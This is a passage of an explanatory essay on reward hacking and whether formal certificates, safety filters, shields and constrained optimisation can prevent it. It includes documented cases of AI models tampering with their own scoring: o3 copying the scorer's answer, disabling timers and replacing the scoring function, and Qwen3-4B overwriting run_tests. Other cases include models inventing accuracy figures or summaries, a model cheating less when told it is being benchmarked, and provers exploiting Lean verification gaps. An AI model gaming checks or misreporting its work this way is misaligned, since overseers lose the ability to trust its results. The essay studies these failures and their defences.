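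Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The robot could leave the attributes omitted from the objective unchanged, which is hard when nobody has listed them, or the person could keep revising the objective as the world changes. Formal specifications suit the second remedy fairly well because they are readable, but someone still has to notice side effects that the specification omits, such as spilled coffee.

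### What the formalists concede

The people who develop these formalisms accept most of this argument. Toro Icarte and colleagues write that a designer may forget to penalise some undesirable change, and the agent may then find unintended ways to maximise its reward. They add: "Reward machines in general do not address this problem." They claim only that the machines may make it easier to specify behaviour that extends over time. Their coffee robot gets no reward if it steps on a decoration, because the designer anticipated that, but it would still earn its reward of 1 if it scratched the floor on the way.

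*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Skalse co-authored, makes a similar concession about safety. Its example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases, so designers may choose a simpler measure that usually agrees with human judgement. That measure may stop matching human judgement once a system optimises it. The specification may therefore have to be highly accurate, especially if the system is good at planning.

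### From a possible hack to an actual one

Defenders of certificates can accept this argument and still deny that the hack matters much in practice. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. Their definition even counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which training is unlikely to discover. They give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

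*Correlated Proxies* calls the definition too restrictive and starts instead from a base policy, such as the model before training. A proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. Its own definition classifies the two contracts differently. Suppose the untrained model writes A 20% of the time, B 79% and C 1%, for an average true worth of 8.32. The reward from the full contract correlates with true worth at 0.73, and optimising it makes the model write A every time, for a worth of 10, so no hacking occurs.

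Without the third postcondition, the correlation is still 0.54, because the untrained model rarely writes C, the program that exploits the gap. A trained model that earns a perfect score is worse than the untrained one if it writes C more than about 17% of the time. The designers could easily miss this, because the correlation makes the proxy look decent. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes how to train a policy that does well even under the least favourable of all the reward functions with a given correlation to the proxy.

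A limit on how much harm a hack can do would be better still. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives one for a related problem that matters for certificates based on a world model, in which the reward is right but the model of the environment is wrong. Here too, reversals are unavoidable on any policy set that contains an open set, unless the model is trivial or ranks all policies correctly, but their size is limited. Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1, the planning horizon is about 10 steps, and the model's probabilities for the next state are never off by more than 0.001 in total. Then if one policy's value is higher than another's by more than about 0.1 in the model, it can't be lower by more than about 0.1 in the real world, where the maximum value is 10. With a horizon of 100 steps, the limit is about 10 out of 100, so the guarantee weakens quickly as plans get longer.

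A comparable limit for rewards would require the proxy and the true reward to stay close in every state. *Correlated Proxies* reports that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, they differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. A clause missing from the specification can have the same effect, as with program C, which gets the highest possible reward but is worth nothing.

The harm from optimising a proxy therefore has to be measured. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measured it in small artificial environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments with up to 512 states. The researchers drew pairs of reward functions at random, took one as the true reward, and blended the two to make ten proxies at various distances from it. They then optimised each proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3% of the experiments,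 the true reward was lower at full strength than at some weaker setting. Almost all the proxies tested were hackable according to the theorem, so optimising a hackable proxy usually did not lead to a decline.

That figure is weak evidence of how often certificates fail. Nobody wrote these rewards for a purpose or derived them from a formal specification, and even where the true reward did not decline, it could still end up far below the best possible. Skalse and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Pan and colleagues built faulty proxies by hand, and optimisation led to hacking in five of nine settings. Tan's Dafny experiments showed that training can find holes in formal specifications too.

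When the true reward does decline, stopping early can help. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that under very general conditions the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger, so after it peaks, further optimisation won't bring it back up. But designers can only detect the peak if they measure the true reward separately, for instance by having people inspect a sample of the accepted programs. The verifier's acceptance rate won't reveal it, because that rate keeps rising as the model switches from A and B to C.

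## The case for certificates as constraints and not as rewards

Both sides of the argument so far assume that the certificate feeds into the reward, an assumption many control engineers would reject. In their field a certificate usually restricts what a machine may do, and the reward, if there is one, covers only the task. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) reserves the term "safety-critical" for systems in which safety is a hard requirement that designers may not trade against performance. Designers make that trade when they combine safety and performance in one reward.

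### How other rewards outbid a penalty

A reward adds its terms together, so a large enough gain in one can offset a loss in another. Suppose a delivery robot gets an extra 0.5 points per trip for taking a blind corner at full speed, which causes a collision on one trip in a thousand. Each collision loses it 100 points, or 0.1 points per trip on average. Speeding therefore gains the robot 0.4 points per trip, and training teaches it to speed even though the penalty registers every collision correctly. A penalty above 500 points would stop this, but a large enough increase in the speed bonus would bring it back.

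Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same complaint about deep learning in general. A penalty coefficient sets a rate of exchange and not the level that a model must reach. A language model that must never give unsafe responses may end up giving a few in return for slightly more helpfulness. Lowering the coefficient also looks like routine tuning, whereas changing "no unsafe responses" to "at most 1%" is a visible change to the requirement. In one of their experiments, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or below and the other six pushed it to 75% or more. (They concede that a finer search might have hit the target.)

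For some tasks, no choice of reward weights works. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that monitors two regions with a neutral zone between them. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible in the zone, but it has to leave the zone after every step there. A reward could give the agent 1 point per step in the zone and w points per step in either region. If w is below 1, the agent returns to the zone every other step, which leaves only half its time for the two regions when they require two-thirds. If w is above 1, it settles in one region and never visits the other. If w is exactly 1, every policy earns the same, so the reward doesn't favour the right one. Giving the regions different weights makes the agent neglect the one with the lower weight.

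The best reply to the outbidding argument is a proof in *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021). It shows that in a deterministic system, under mild assumptions, some finite penalty for failure always makes the optimal controller safe, and that any larger penalty works too. Outbidding is therefore avoidable when safety means never entering a failure state. But designers often can't compute how large the penalty must be, partly because of discounting. If rewards are multiplied by 0.9 for each step of delay, a crash ten steps away counts for 35% of its penalty, and one fifty steps away for 0.5%. To deter a move that gains 4 points now, the penalty must exceed about 11 in the first case and about 780 in the second. A very large penalty can hamper exploration, but Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark in which penalties outperformed specialised constrained methods.

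Their theorem is about the optimal controller, but a half-trained policy isn't optimal. Control engineers want a guarantee that holds for any policy, however bad.

### From a proposed action to a safe one

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors. At each step, the policy proposes an action and the filter tests it against the barrier condition. The robot executes the action if it passes; otherwise, the filter substitutes the nearest action that passes.

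Take a robot on a line, with a wall at position 0. Its position is q, in metres, and it sets its velocity v directly. The barrier function is simply h = q. For continuous motion the barrier condition is

rate of change of h ≥ −α · h,

where α sets how quickly the robot may use up its remaining clearance. Here h changes at rate v, so with α = 1 the condition becomes v ≥ −q. At position 0.5 the policy proposes a velocity of −2. The condition requires at least −0.5, so the robot moves at −0.5. A proposal of −0.3 or +1 would have passed unchanged.

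The limit tightens as the robot approaches the wall, so the robot slows down and, as in the earlier example, never uses up its clearance. Placing a million-point reward behind the wall would change the actions the policy proposes but not what the robot does.

When the robot moves in a plane, the filter corrects only its motion towards the wall. If the robot proposes to move at −2 towards the wall and 1 along it, the filter changes the first number to −0.5 and leaves the second alone. With a single condition, Yang and colleagues compute the correction from a short formula. With several, the filter must solve a small optimisation problem at every step.

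Real controllers update their actions only at intervals, which can break the guarantee. If the robot held its velocity of −0.5 for two seconds, it would end up half a metre inside the wall. Yang and colleagues prove that the error approaches zero as the interval shrinks. With an interval of 0.01 seconds and α = 1, the condition is approximately the step-by-step one described earlier, with ρ = 0.99.

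This robot can also stop instantly, which most machines can't. A drone that flies at 10 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop. If it is flying straight at a wall 8 metres away and can only brake, it will crash, even though it hasn't hit anything yet. Its barrier function therefore has to include its speed. Some filters do without a barrier function by simulating a fallback manoeuvre, such as full braking. If the drone could still stop safely after the proposed action, the filter allows the action. If not, the filter carries out the fallback, which an earlier check has already shown to be safe.

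### Shields for rules about sequences

A shield enforces safety rules about the order and timing of events. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. A learner opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save energy. The temporal-logic specification requires the level to stay above 0 and below 100 litres, and the valve to stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The designers use learning because they don't know how energy use depends on the water level, but they know that an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second and that between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out.

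Software combines the specification with these bounds into a game between the system and its environment. The game has 602 states in this example, and the software finds those from which the system can avoid a violation for ever, whatever the environment does. The shield then blocks only the actions that could lead out of those states. In particular, it blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93, a limit that nobody had to write into the specification. Over three seconds as much as 6 litres could flow in and none out, so a tank at 94 could reach 100.

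A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace an unsafe action after the learner chooses it. Either way it works from the first step of training, so the learner doesn't have to overflow the tank to learn to avoid it. Alshiekh and colleagues also tried large penalties without a shield, in a small grid world with bombs. That learner did not reach the highest reward, while a shielded learner and an unshielded one without the large penalties both did. This fits the warning about oversized penalties, though one grid world is weak evidence.

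In random environments it may be impossible to rule out every accident. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a shield that blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold set by the user, for example a 5% chance of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. The risk calculation assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible after the action. An agent that instead took an independent 5% risk twenty times would have about a 64% chance of failing. A threshold therefore restores some of the agent's ability to trade safety for reward.

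### Constrained optimisation

Designers who can't say which individual actions are unsafe can still limit the total harm. In constrained reinforcement learning, the policy maximises its expected reward while keeping an expected cost at or below a limit d. The usual method subtracts λ · (cost − d) from the reward. During training, it raises the multiplier λ while the cost exceeds d and lowers it while the cost is below d. For the delivery robot, the penalty for a collision would keep rising until the robot slowed down, however large the bonus for speed.

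Ramirez and colleagues tried this on their classifier, using the same 20 values to set how fast the multiplier changed. The classifier hit the 70% target for 15 of them, with 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the penalty coefficient that came closest to the target. The monitoring task is harder because no fixed value of the multipliers produces the right behaviour. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve it by letting the multipliers keep changing after training. While the agent stays in one region, the weight on the other region grows until the agent goes there.

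Researchers have also applied constrained optimisation to language models. Safe RLHF, a method by Dai and colleagues that *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) builds on, trains one model of helpfulness and one of harm from human comparisons. It then maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on average harm. But the average can meet the limit even when some answers are very harmful. If 99 answers have a harm score of −1 and one has a score of +50, the average is about −0.5, which meets a limit of 0. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation" and prevents it by counting negative scores as zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit, and proposes a version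 that meets it with high probability. The harm score also comes from a learned model, and the policy can exploit that model's errors.

*Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) classes such methods as soft constraints, because nothing stops the system from taking an unsafe action while it learns. Constrained optimisation falls between rewards and hard constraints, because the system can exceed the limit for a higher reward on any given occasion, but not permanently.

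### Why the theorem on proxies does not apply

According to a theorem by Skalse and colleagues, almost any proxy reverses the true reward's ranking of some pair of policies. A filter removes some of the behaviour that the system can produce and doesn't rank the rest, so it has no ranking that could be reversed.

In principle, every system has a perfect safety filter, which intervenes only when an action would take the system out of its largest safe set. Hsu and colleagues show that a policy trained behind this filter on the task reward alone can do as well as the best policy that obeys the safety condition. Designers can therefore leave safety out of the reward and don't have to decide how many points to deduct for a collision.

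The theorem still applies to the task reward, which remains hackable because policies behind the filter can usually still randomise among safe actions. A filter against collisions would have let the Coast Runners boat keep circling for green blocks. The filter limits only the kind of damage that its specification covers.

### Caution, deadlock and conflicting conditions

A filter does not determine whether the task gets done. A robot that never moves will never collide, but Hsu and colleagues note that some customers may be dissatisfied with it. They also recall early self-driving cars that failed to merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead.

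Filters become over-cautious because a perfect one would need the largest safe set, which is usually too hard to compute. The computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit of the standard method at six. With 100 grid points per variable, six variables need a trillion points. The humanoid that Yang and colleagues trained has 12 joints in its lower body, and a grid over their positions and velocities would need 10⁴⁸. Engineers therefore use smaller safe sets, and the filter blocks some actions that would have been safe. In motor racing, where a car has to drive close to its physical limits, this caution makes the car slower. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) notes that such systems often need a task-dependent trade-off between performance and conservatism. When engineers choose the safety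 margin, they therefore face the trade-off that the constraint was supposed to remove.

A filter can also leave a robot stuck. If the goal lies behind the wall, the permitted action nearest to "straight ahead" is to creep forward more and more slowly, so the filter keeps selecting it and never steers the robot around the wall. Kushwaha and Biron list such deadlocks among the open problems for barrier filters, along with cases where the filter permits no action.

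Two reasonable conditions can leave the filter with no permitted action. If the robot is again 0.5 m from the wall and a forklift one metre away on the other side approaches at 2 m/s, the wall condition requires a velocity of at least −0.5 m/s. The same condition applied to the gap between the robot and the forklift requires −1 m/s or lower, so no velocity satisfies both. The filter then needs a rule for choosing the least bad action. The shields of Pranger and Könighofer fall back on the least risky action available, which keeps the system running but gives up the guarantee.

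### The model behind the filter

A filter has to predict an action's consequences to block the action before it does harm. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of shielding, and argue that it is unavoidable. Nine years later, Pranger and Könighofer report that shielding is well studied but little used in reinforcement learning. Their software removes much of the engineering work, but users still have to describe the environment.

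The model can be crude as long as its errors make the shield more cautious. The water-tank shield's model leaves out heating and has only rough bounds on the flow. But if the valve actually lets in 3 litres a second, opening it at 93 could bring the level to 102, and the proof doesn't cover that tank. Training makes such errors more dangerous. If a policy gets more reward by moving fast near obstacles, it can learn to do so wherever the filter wrongly allows it. This is reward hacking through errors in the filter's model, and it can happen even though the reward contains no safety term.

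Models are hardest to obtain when the environment includes people. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes safety filters for dialogue because a remark that seems harmless now can make later harm unavoidable. In its example, an AI system should change its advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl before the user reaches for the wrong one. The filter would have to predict what a person will do after reading a sentence, and nobody can bound that the way a flow rate can be bounded in litres per second.

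### A policy that never learns the constraint

At 0.5 m from the wall, proposals of −2 and −0.5 lead to the same movement and the same task reward, so training doesn't favor the safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that a learner whose shield corrects it without punishment "never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions". Punishing the corrected proposals discourages them but doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids them. In both cases, the shield must stay on after training.

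That is a serious burden for a robot with noisy sensors and little computing power to spare, and it makes safety depend entirely on one component. Yang and colleagues therefore use the barrier function during training both in the filter, which corrects each unsafe action, and in a penalty, which trains the policy to need fewer corrections. When run without the filter, policies trained this way did much better than policies trained with the filter alone. While the filter is on, it blocks unsafe actions even if the policy has learned to incur the penalty to gain speed. Once the engineers remove the filter, the robot's safety depends on what the policy learned from the penalty, and the guarantee no longer applies.

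## Which documented reward hacks would a certificate have stopped?

Researchers have recorded reward hacks since the 1990s. For each one, we can ask which step between the designer's intention and the system's behaviour failed, and what certificate the designer could have written beforehand to prevent it.

Whether a certificate would have stopped a reward hack depends mostly on the kind of hack. Some systems tamper with their own scoring, which a separate checker can prevent. Others exploit a reward that lacks a condition its designers could have written. The hardest cases involve goals that nobody yet knows how to state formally.

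### Interfering with the scoring machinery

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's reasoning model o3 cheated on METR's tests of programming and AI research. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scorer worked out the correct answer, timed o3's program and checked its output against that answer. o3's program found the scorer's answer in memory and returned it. It also switched off the synchronisation that the timer relied on, so it seemed to take almost no time. In another task, o3 returned an object that counted as equal to anything, so it always matched the right answer. In a third, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success.

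A clearer description of the task would not have helped. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics chip followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. In a different task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. The fault was in the checker, and the remedy is to put it where the program can't reach it. If METR had run o3's code in isolation, timed it from outside and accepted only plain numbers from it, all three hacks would have failed, with no formal proof needed.

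A proof would have blocked only part of the hack on the graphics chip. If o3 had needed to prove that its program gave the right output for every input, copying the scorer's answer would not have worked. But the task also rewarded speed, and a proof of correctness doesn't cover how long a program takes on a real chip. Someone still has to measure that with a timer the program can't alter.

METR found hacks in 0.7% of o3's runs on one collection of tasks, HCAST, and in about 30% on another, RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run. o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which may explain the difference, though those tasks may also have been harder. A sound proof checker has an advantage over a test suite here, because designers can safely publish it. Reading the checker's code doesn't help anyone get a false proof accepted, whereas a program that knows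 a test suite's expected outputs can simply print them.

A system can tamper with its test without understanding what it is doing. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve programs by making random changes and keeping the versions that score best. In one experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched a target stored in text files. One program deleted the files, and the test then gave every program a perfect score. Write-protecting the files would have prevented this.

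*Steering RL Training* directly tested whether protecting the checker works. The study rewarded Qwen3-4B, a small language model, for solving programming problems. The environment judged each solution by calling a function, run_tests, that the model could overwrite. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack 0.09% of the time. In every run it found the loophole within about 100 training steps, and it then hacked 79% of the problems. In another 14% it overwrote the function even though its solution was correct. When the researchers closed the loophole during training, the model hacked about 0% of the time, even in an evaluation where the loophole was open. Protecting the checker therefore kept the model from learning the hack, at least for this model and loophole.

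In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 larger models on multi-step tasks such as analysing logs. At first, the scoring files were in the same workspace as the task, as in several public benchmarks, and the models hacked 6.5% of the time on average. After Thaman protected the files, restricted access and made the output checks stricter, the rate fell to 0.8%. The models still succeeded at the tasks about as often (82.8%, compared with 83.2% before).

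Not all of that improvement came from separating the checker. In more than half of the hacks, the model skipped or forged steps or read answers from nearby files, without changing the scoring code. In one task, a model had to train a classifier and report its accuracy, but the checker only looked for three numbers in the report and a classifier file. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker's code, made up plausible numbers and submitted an empty file. Locking the checker would not have prevented this, because the checker ran as written.

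### Missing conditions

The Coast Runners boat is the best-known example of a missing condition. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat rewarded with the game's score, which comes from hitting targets. The boat found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, but still scored 20% more than human players on average. The temporal-logic condition "eventually finish the race" rejects every run in which the boat circles without finishing.

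Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They first rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduces the problem to a row of a few positions. Each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If designers add 3 points for each move towards the goal, a move forward gains 2 points and a move back loses 1. Going forward and back gains 1 point each time, so with no time limit, repeating this eventually earns more than reaching the goal.

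Requiring the agent to eventually reach the goal rules out endless circling. So does requiring some function, such as the length of the remaining route, to fall with every move, because it can't keep falling around a closed loop. Potential-based shaping instead changes the reward, subtracting on the return trip what it added on the way out, so that circling brings no net gain. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) guards against such cycles more simply, by giving the bonus for each subtask only once per episode.

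The flipped Lego brick also came from a reward for partial progress. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) reports that the arm flipped the brick because the designers had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on it. They gave this reward when the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, assuming this was possible only if the arm was holding it. With the wrong reference point, that assumption was false. A designer who had tried to prove formally that the arm held the brick in every position that earned the reward could have found the flipped brick as a counterexample before training.

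The designers of the arm and the bicycle already knew the condition they wanted, but they rewarded partial progress because chance successes were too rare to learn from. When the brick researchers rewarded only a finished stack, the arm made no progress from the usual starting position. Starting some attempts with the brick already in its grip didn't help. The arm learned to stack only when attempts began at random points along successful runs, and then it needed less than an hour of experience on 16 simulated robots. A certificate for the finished stack would have stopped the arm from earning reward by flipping the brick, but the arm would not have learned to stack from that reward alone.

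### What a sorting program must satisfy

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving them. Lehman and colleagues report that researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that passed the tests by always returning an empty list.

"The output is in order" is a valid formal property. It means that no value in the output is larger than one that comes after it. An empty list has no values, so it satisfies the property. A verifier would therefore accept GenProg's program, which returns an empty list, just as it would accept the list search that returns the length without looking at the list, and the proof would need no loop invariants.

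Adding a condition helps only if it is the right one. For example, if the input is 3, 1, 3, the correct output is 1, 3, 3.

| Required of the output | A wrong output that passes |
|---|---|
| In order | The empty list |
| In order, same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, same length, using only values from the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| In order, same length, using every value from the input and no others | 1, 1, 3 |
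| In order and a permutation of the input | None |

A permutation contains each value exactly as often as the input does. For a list of numbers, only one output is both a permutation of the input and in ascending order, because the smallest value must come first, then the smallest of the remaining values, and so on. Few specifications determine the output this tightly. If the program sorts customer records by surname, for example, the contract allows two customers called Smith to appear in either order.

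The contract must also cover more than the output. If the program can change the input list, the permutation condition must refer to the original list, or the program could empty the input, return an empty list, and pass. A program that never finishes never returns a wrong answer, so the verifier must also require a proof that it stops. In another GenProg project, researchers limited each program's processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since sleeping uses none.

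Nobody needs a proof to catch the empty list. A single test that compares the output with 1, 3, 3 would do it. A proof becomes useful when a program recognises the tests and treats them as special cases. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, gave models programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. A program could pass every test only by giving a wrong answer on purpose, for instance by checking for that particular input. A verifier with a correct contract would reject such a program. (If the designers had put the same mistake into the contract, the verifier would have enforced it.)

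This was one of eight settings in which Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured specification gaming. They compared four pairs of open-weight models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The training always included verifiable rewards for mathematics and code. Gaming increased in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may come from greater ability, since some of the models from before the training struggled to get far enough in a task to cheat.

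### Goals that nobody can yet write formally

Most of the other settings in that study resemble ordinary office work. In one, a model answered customers' questions and had to share a rating link at the end of each conversation. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured how much more often it withheld the link from angry customers than from friendly ones. In another, a model had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring script, which checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of the missing article.

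Two simple formal rules would block both hacks: always share the link, and report any empty file. But these rules don't define good customer service or an accurate summary. A model that had to report empty files could still invent its summaries of the other articles, and no known formula distinguishes an accurate summary from a plausible invention. In the empty-file test, when the researchers gave models a plain instruction to skip any task they couldn't solve, the rate of made-up answers fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model.

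Scientific problems can be just as hard to specify. Lehman and colleagues describe an attempt to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. An evolutionary algorithm produced structures that scored very high on a standard geological criterion, but an expert dismissed them as chaotic piles of rock that nobody with any experience of seismic data would accept. The criterion was precise, but it left out what the expert knew about how real rock looks.

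### Ten cases in hindsight

| Case | Broken link | What would have blocked it | Could designers have written it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved program deletes the target files | Checker | Protected files | Yes |
| Language models alter tests, timers or scoring code | Checker | A checker out of the program's reach | Yes |
| Boat circles for points | Specification | "Eventually finish the race" | Yes |
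| Bicycle rides in circles | Numerical reward | "Eventually reach the goal" | Yes |
| Arm flips the block | Numerical reward | A reward only for a finished stack | Yes, but the arm may learn nothing |
| Sorting program returns an empty list | Specification | "In order and a permutation of the input" | Yes |
| Program treats a test as a special case | Specification | A proof for every input | Yes, for well-defined problems |
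| Model withholds the rating link | Specification | "Always share the link" | This rule, but not the goal |
| Model makes up a summary | Specification | "Report empty files" | This rule, but not the goal |
| Evolved rock structures look absurd | Specification | Nothing known | No |

A protected checker or a condition on the finished task could have blocked seven of the ten hacks. Only the special-cased test required a proof, although trying to prove the assumption about the brick might also have exposed that mistake. The rest required better isolation or a better specification, which ordinary tests could then have enforced. These cases are therefore stronger evidence for careful specification than for certificates.

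Even seven may be too high. Lehman and colleagues warn that people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know about it, and a certificate written after a hack always looks sufficient. One of their stories shows how a repair can fail. A researcher evolved simulated creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height of their centre of gravity. Some creatures grew into tall towers and scored well without moving. The researcher then measured how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Creatures then evolved with a heavy head on a long pole. They fell over head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air, which improved some scores almost tenfold. Both measures were precise enough to serve as formal specifications, and the second must have looked adequate to the researcher after seeing the towers.

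Another team used an evolutionary algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model to forbid this, but the next results broke a different physical law.

Hindsight matters less for conditions that engineers would demand of any program. Sorting textbooks give the permutation condition, and verifiers commonly require a proof that a program stops. Many also check that no calculation produces a number too large for the computer to store. That check could have prevented a hack from 1997 without anyone foreseeing it. A researcher was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and some of the evolved controllers applied forces so large that the stored number rolled over to zero. The simulator then scored their landings as perfectly gentle.

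The count also doesn't measure how common each kind of hack is. Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, and the table includes only hacks that somebody noticed. Measured rates vary widely between models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when the AI safety firm Gray Swan ran models through 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra hacked 0.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Gray Swan's definition includes tampering with the scorer, but it also includes hacks that a protected scorer would not prevent, such as freeing disk space by deleting a file another team was using.

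Low cheating rates may partly reflect models recognising that they are in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed (57% to 53%). The comparison used a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

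## Can the checker itself be fooled?

Designers can safely publish a proof checker's code only if the checker is sound and the program that assigns the reward acts on the checker's result. In several recent cases the program did not, and provers received rewards for false proofs even though Lean's core had worked correctly. Since July 2026, people working with AI have also found faults in the core.

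### From a text file to a reward

A prover submits a text file, which Lean parses into commands. A large program called the elaborator then fills in everything the author left implicit, runs the tactics, and assembles a proof with every step spelled out. The kernel checks this proof. Carneiro (2024) calls the small kernel a kind of backup plan, because the elaborator is much bigger and more likely to contain bugs.

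If the kernel accepts the proof, Lean adds the theorem to its environment, the record of everything proved so far. Authors can write a placeholder for a missing step in a proof. Lean then assumes that step as an extra axiom and issues a warning, but the file still compiles. A finished proof normally depends on at most three standard axioms. Finally, a server collects Lean's messages and reports success or failure, which the training program turns into a reward of 1 or 0.

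A sound kernel guarantees that every theorem it accepts follows from the axioms used. This guarantee doesn't protect a training run in three cases, all of which have happened: the theorem never reached the kernel, the server ignored the kernel's rejection, or the axioms included the placeholder.

### A theorem that did not exist

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained two provers, one with 671 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Each proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise. The large model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench. The small one solved 13 that the large one missed, often with a technique for handling the sizes of finite sets that the large model never used. Ren and colleagues discussed this under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning".

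Lean users then looked at the published proofs. *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025) reports that at least three were false: two of the small model's PutnamBench solutions and one solution from miniF2F, a collection of competition problems. These proofs relied on a command that searches Lean's library for a way to finish the proof and leaves a placeholder if it finds none. The technique with set sizes caused a separate error.

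Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced how the two problems hid each other. Lean suppresses an error message that contains this kind of placeholder, on the assumption that it has already reported the placeholder. The search command had not reported it, so no message appeared. The separate error had also stopped Lean before it added the theorem to the environment, so the kernel never received it. The server found no errors and reported success.

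A Lean developer in the same discussion called this a user-interface bug rather than a soundness bug, because nobody could use the false theorem to prove anything else. That is mathematically correct, but it doesn't protect training, where a policy gets its reward as soon as the server reports success. Running the kernel again on the saved output would not have caught the problem, since the theorem wasn't there. Checking which axioms the theorem used would have caught it, because Lean would have returned an error saying that no such theorem existed.

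### A success rate of 99.83%

*Potential tactic bug* (Gittis, 2025) describes a prover whose success rate on miniF2F jumped to 99.83% during training. Every proof exploited the same bug, a bad interaction between two tactics that made Lean display "No Goals" at the end of an argument that made no sense. The kernel rejected the argument, and Lean showed the error next to the theorem's name, but Gittis had always checked the end of the proof.

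This is a clear case of reward hacking. The kernel's verdict was correct, but the reward came from a different signal, and training exploited the difference between them. Gittis noticed because the score was absurd. DeepSeek's false proofs raised a believable total by only a few problems, and outsiders, not DeepSeek, found them.

### What an axiom audit removed

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how much difference such errors can make. They trained nothing. They took three existing provers and either sampled whole proofs or ran a tree search, which splits a theorem into subgoals and spends more attempts where earlier ones scored well. Part of that score was the share of attempts that a Lean server accepted after compiling them and scanning for placeholders. Vamshi and Yang then asked Lean to list the axioms behind every accepted proof. The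 small DeepSeek model's results on 659 PutnamBench problems changed considerably:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved, according to the server | Solved, after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Between 31% and 44% of the apparent solutions relied on the placeholder. Going from 32 to 128 samples added five apparent solutions, but the audit removed four of them. These are single runs, and Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the false solutions to the search method. With 128 attempts, the false share was almost the same for sampling (44%) and tree search (43%), so the search apparently found more of both valid and false proofs.

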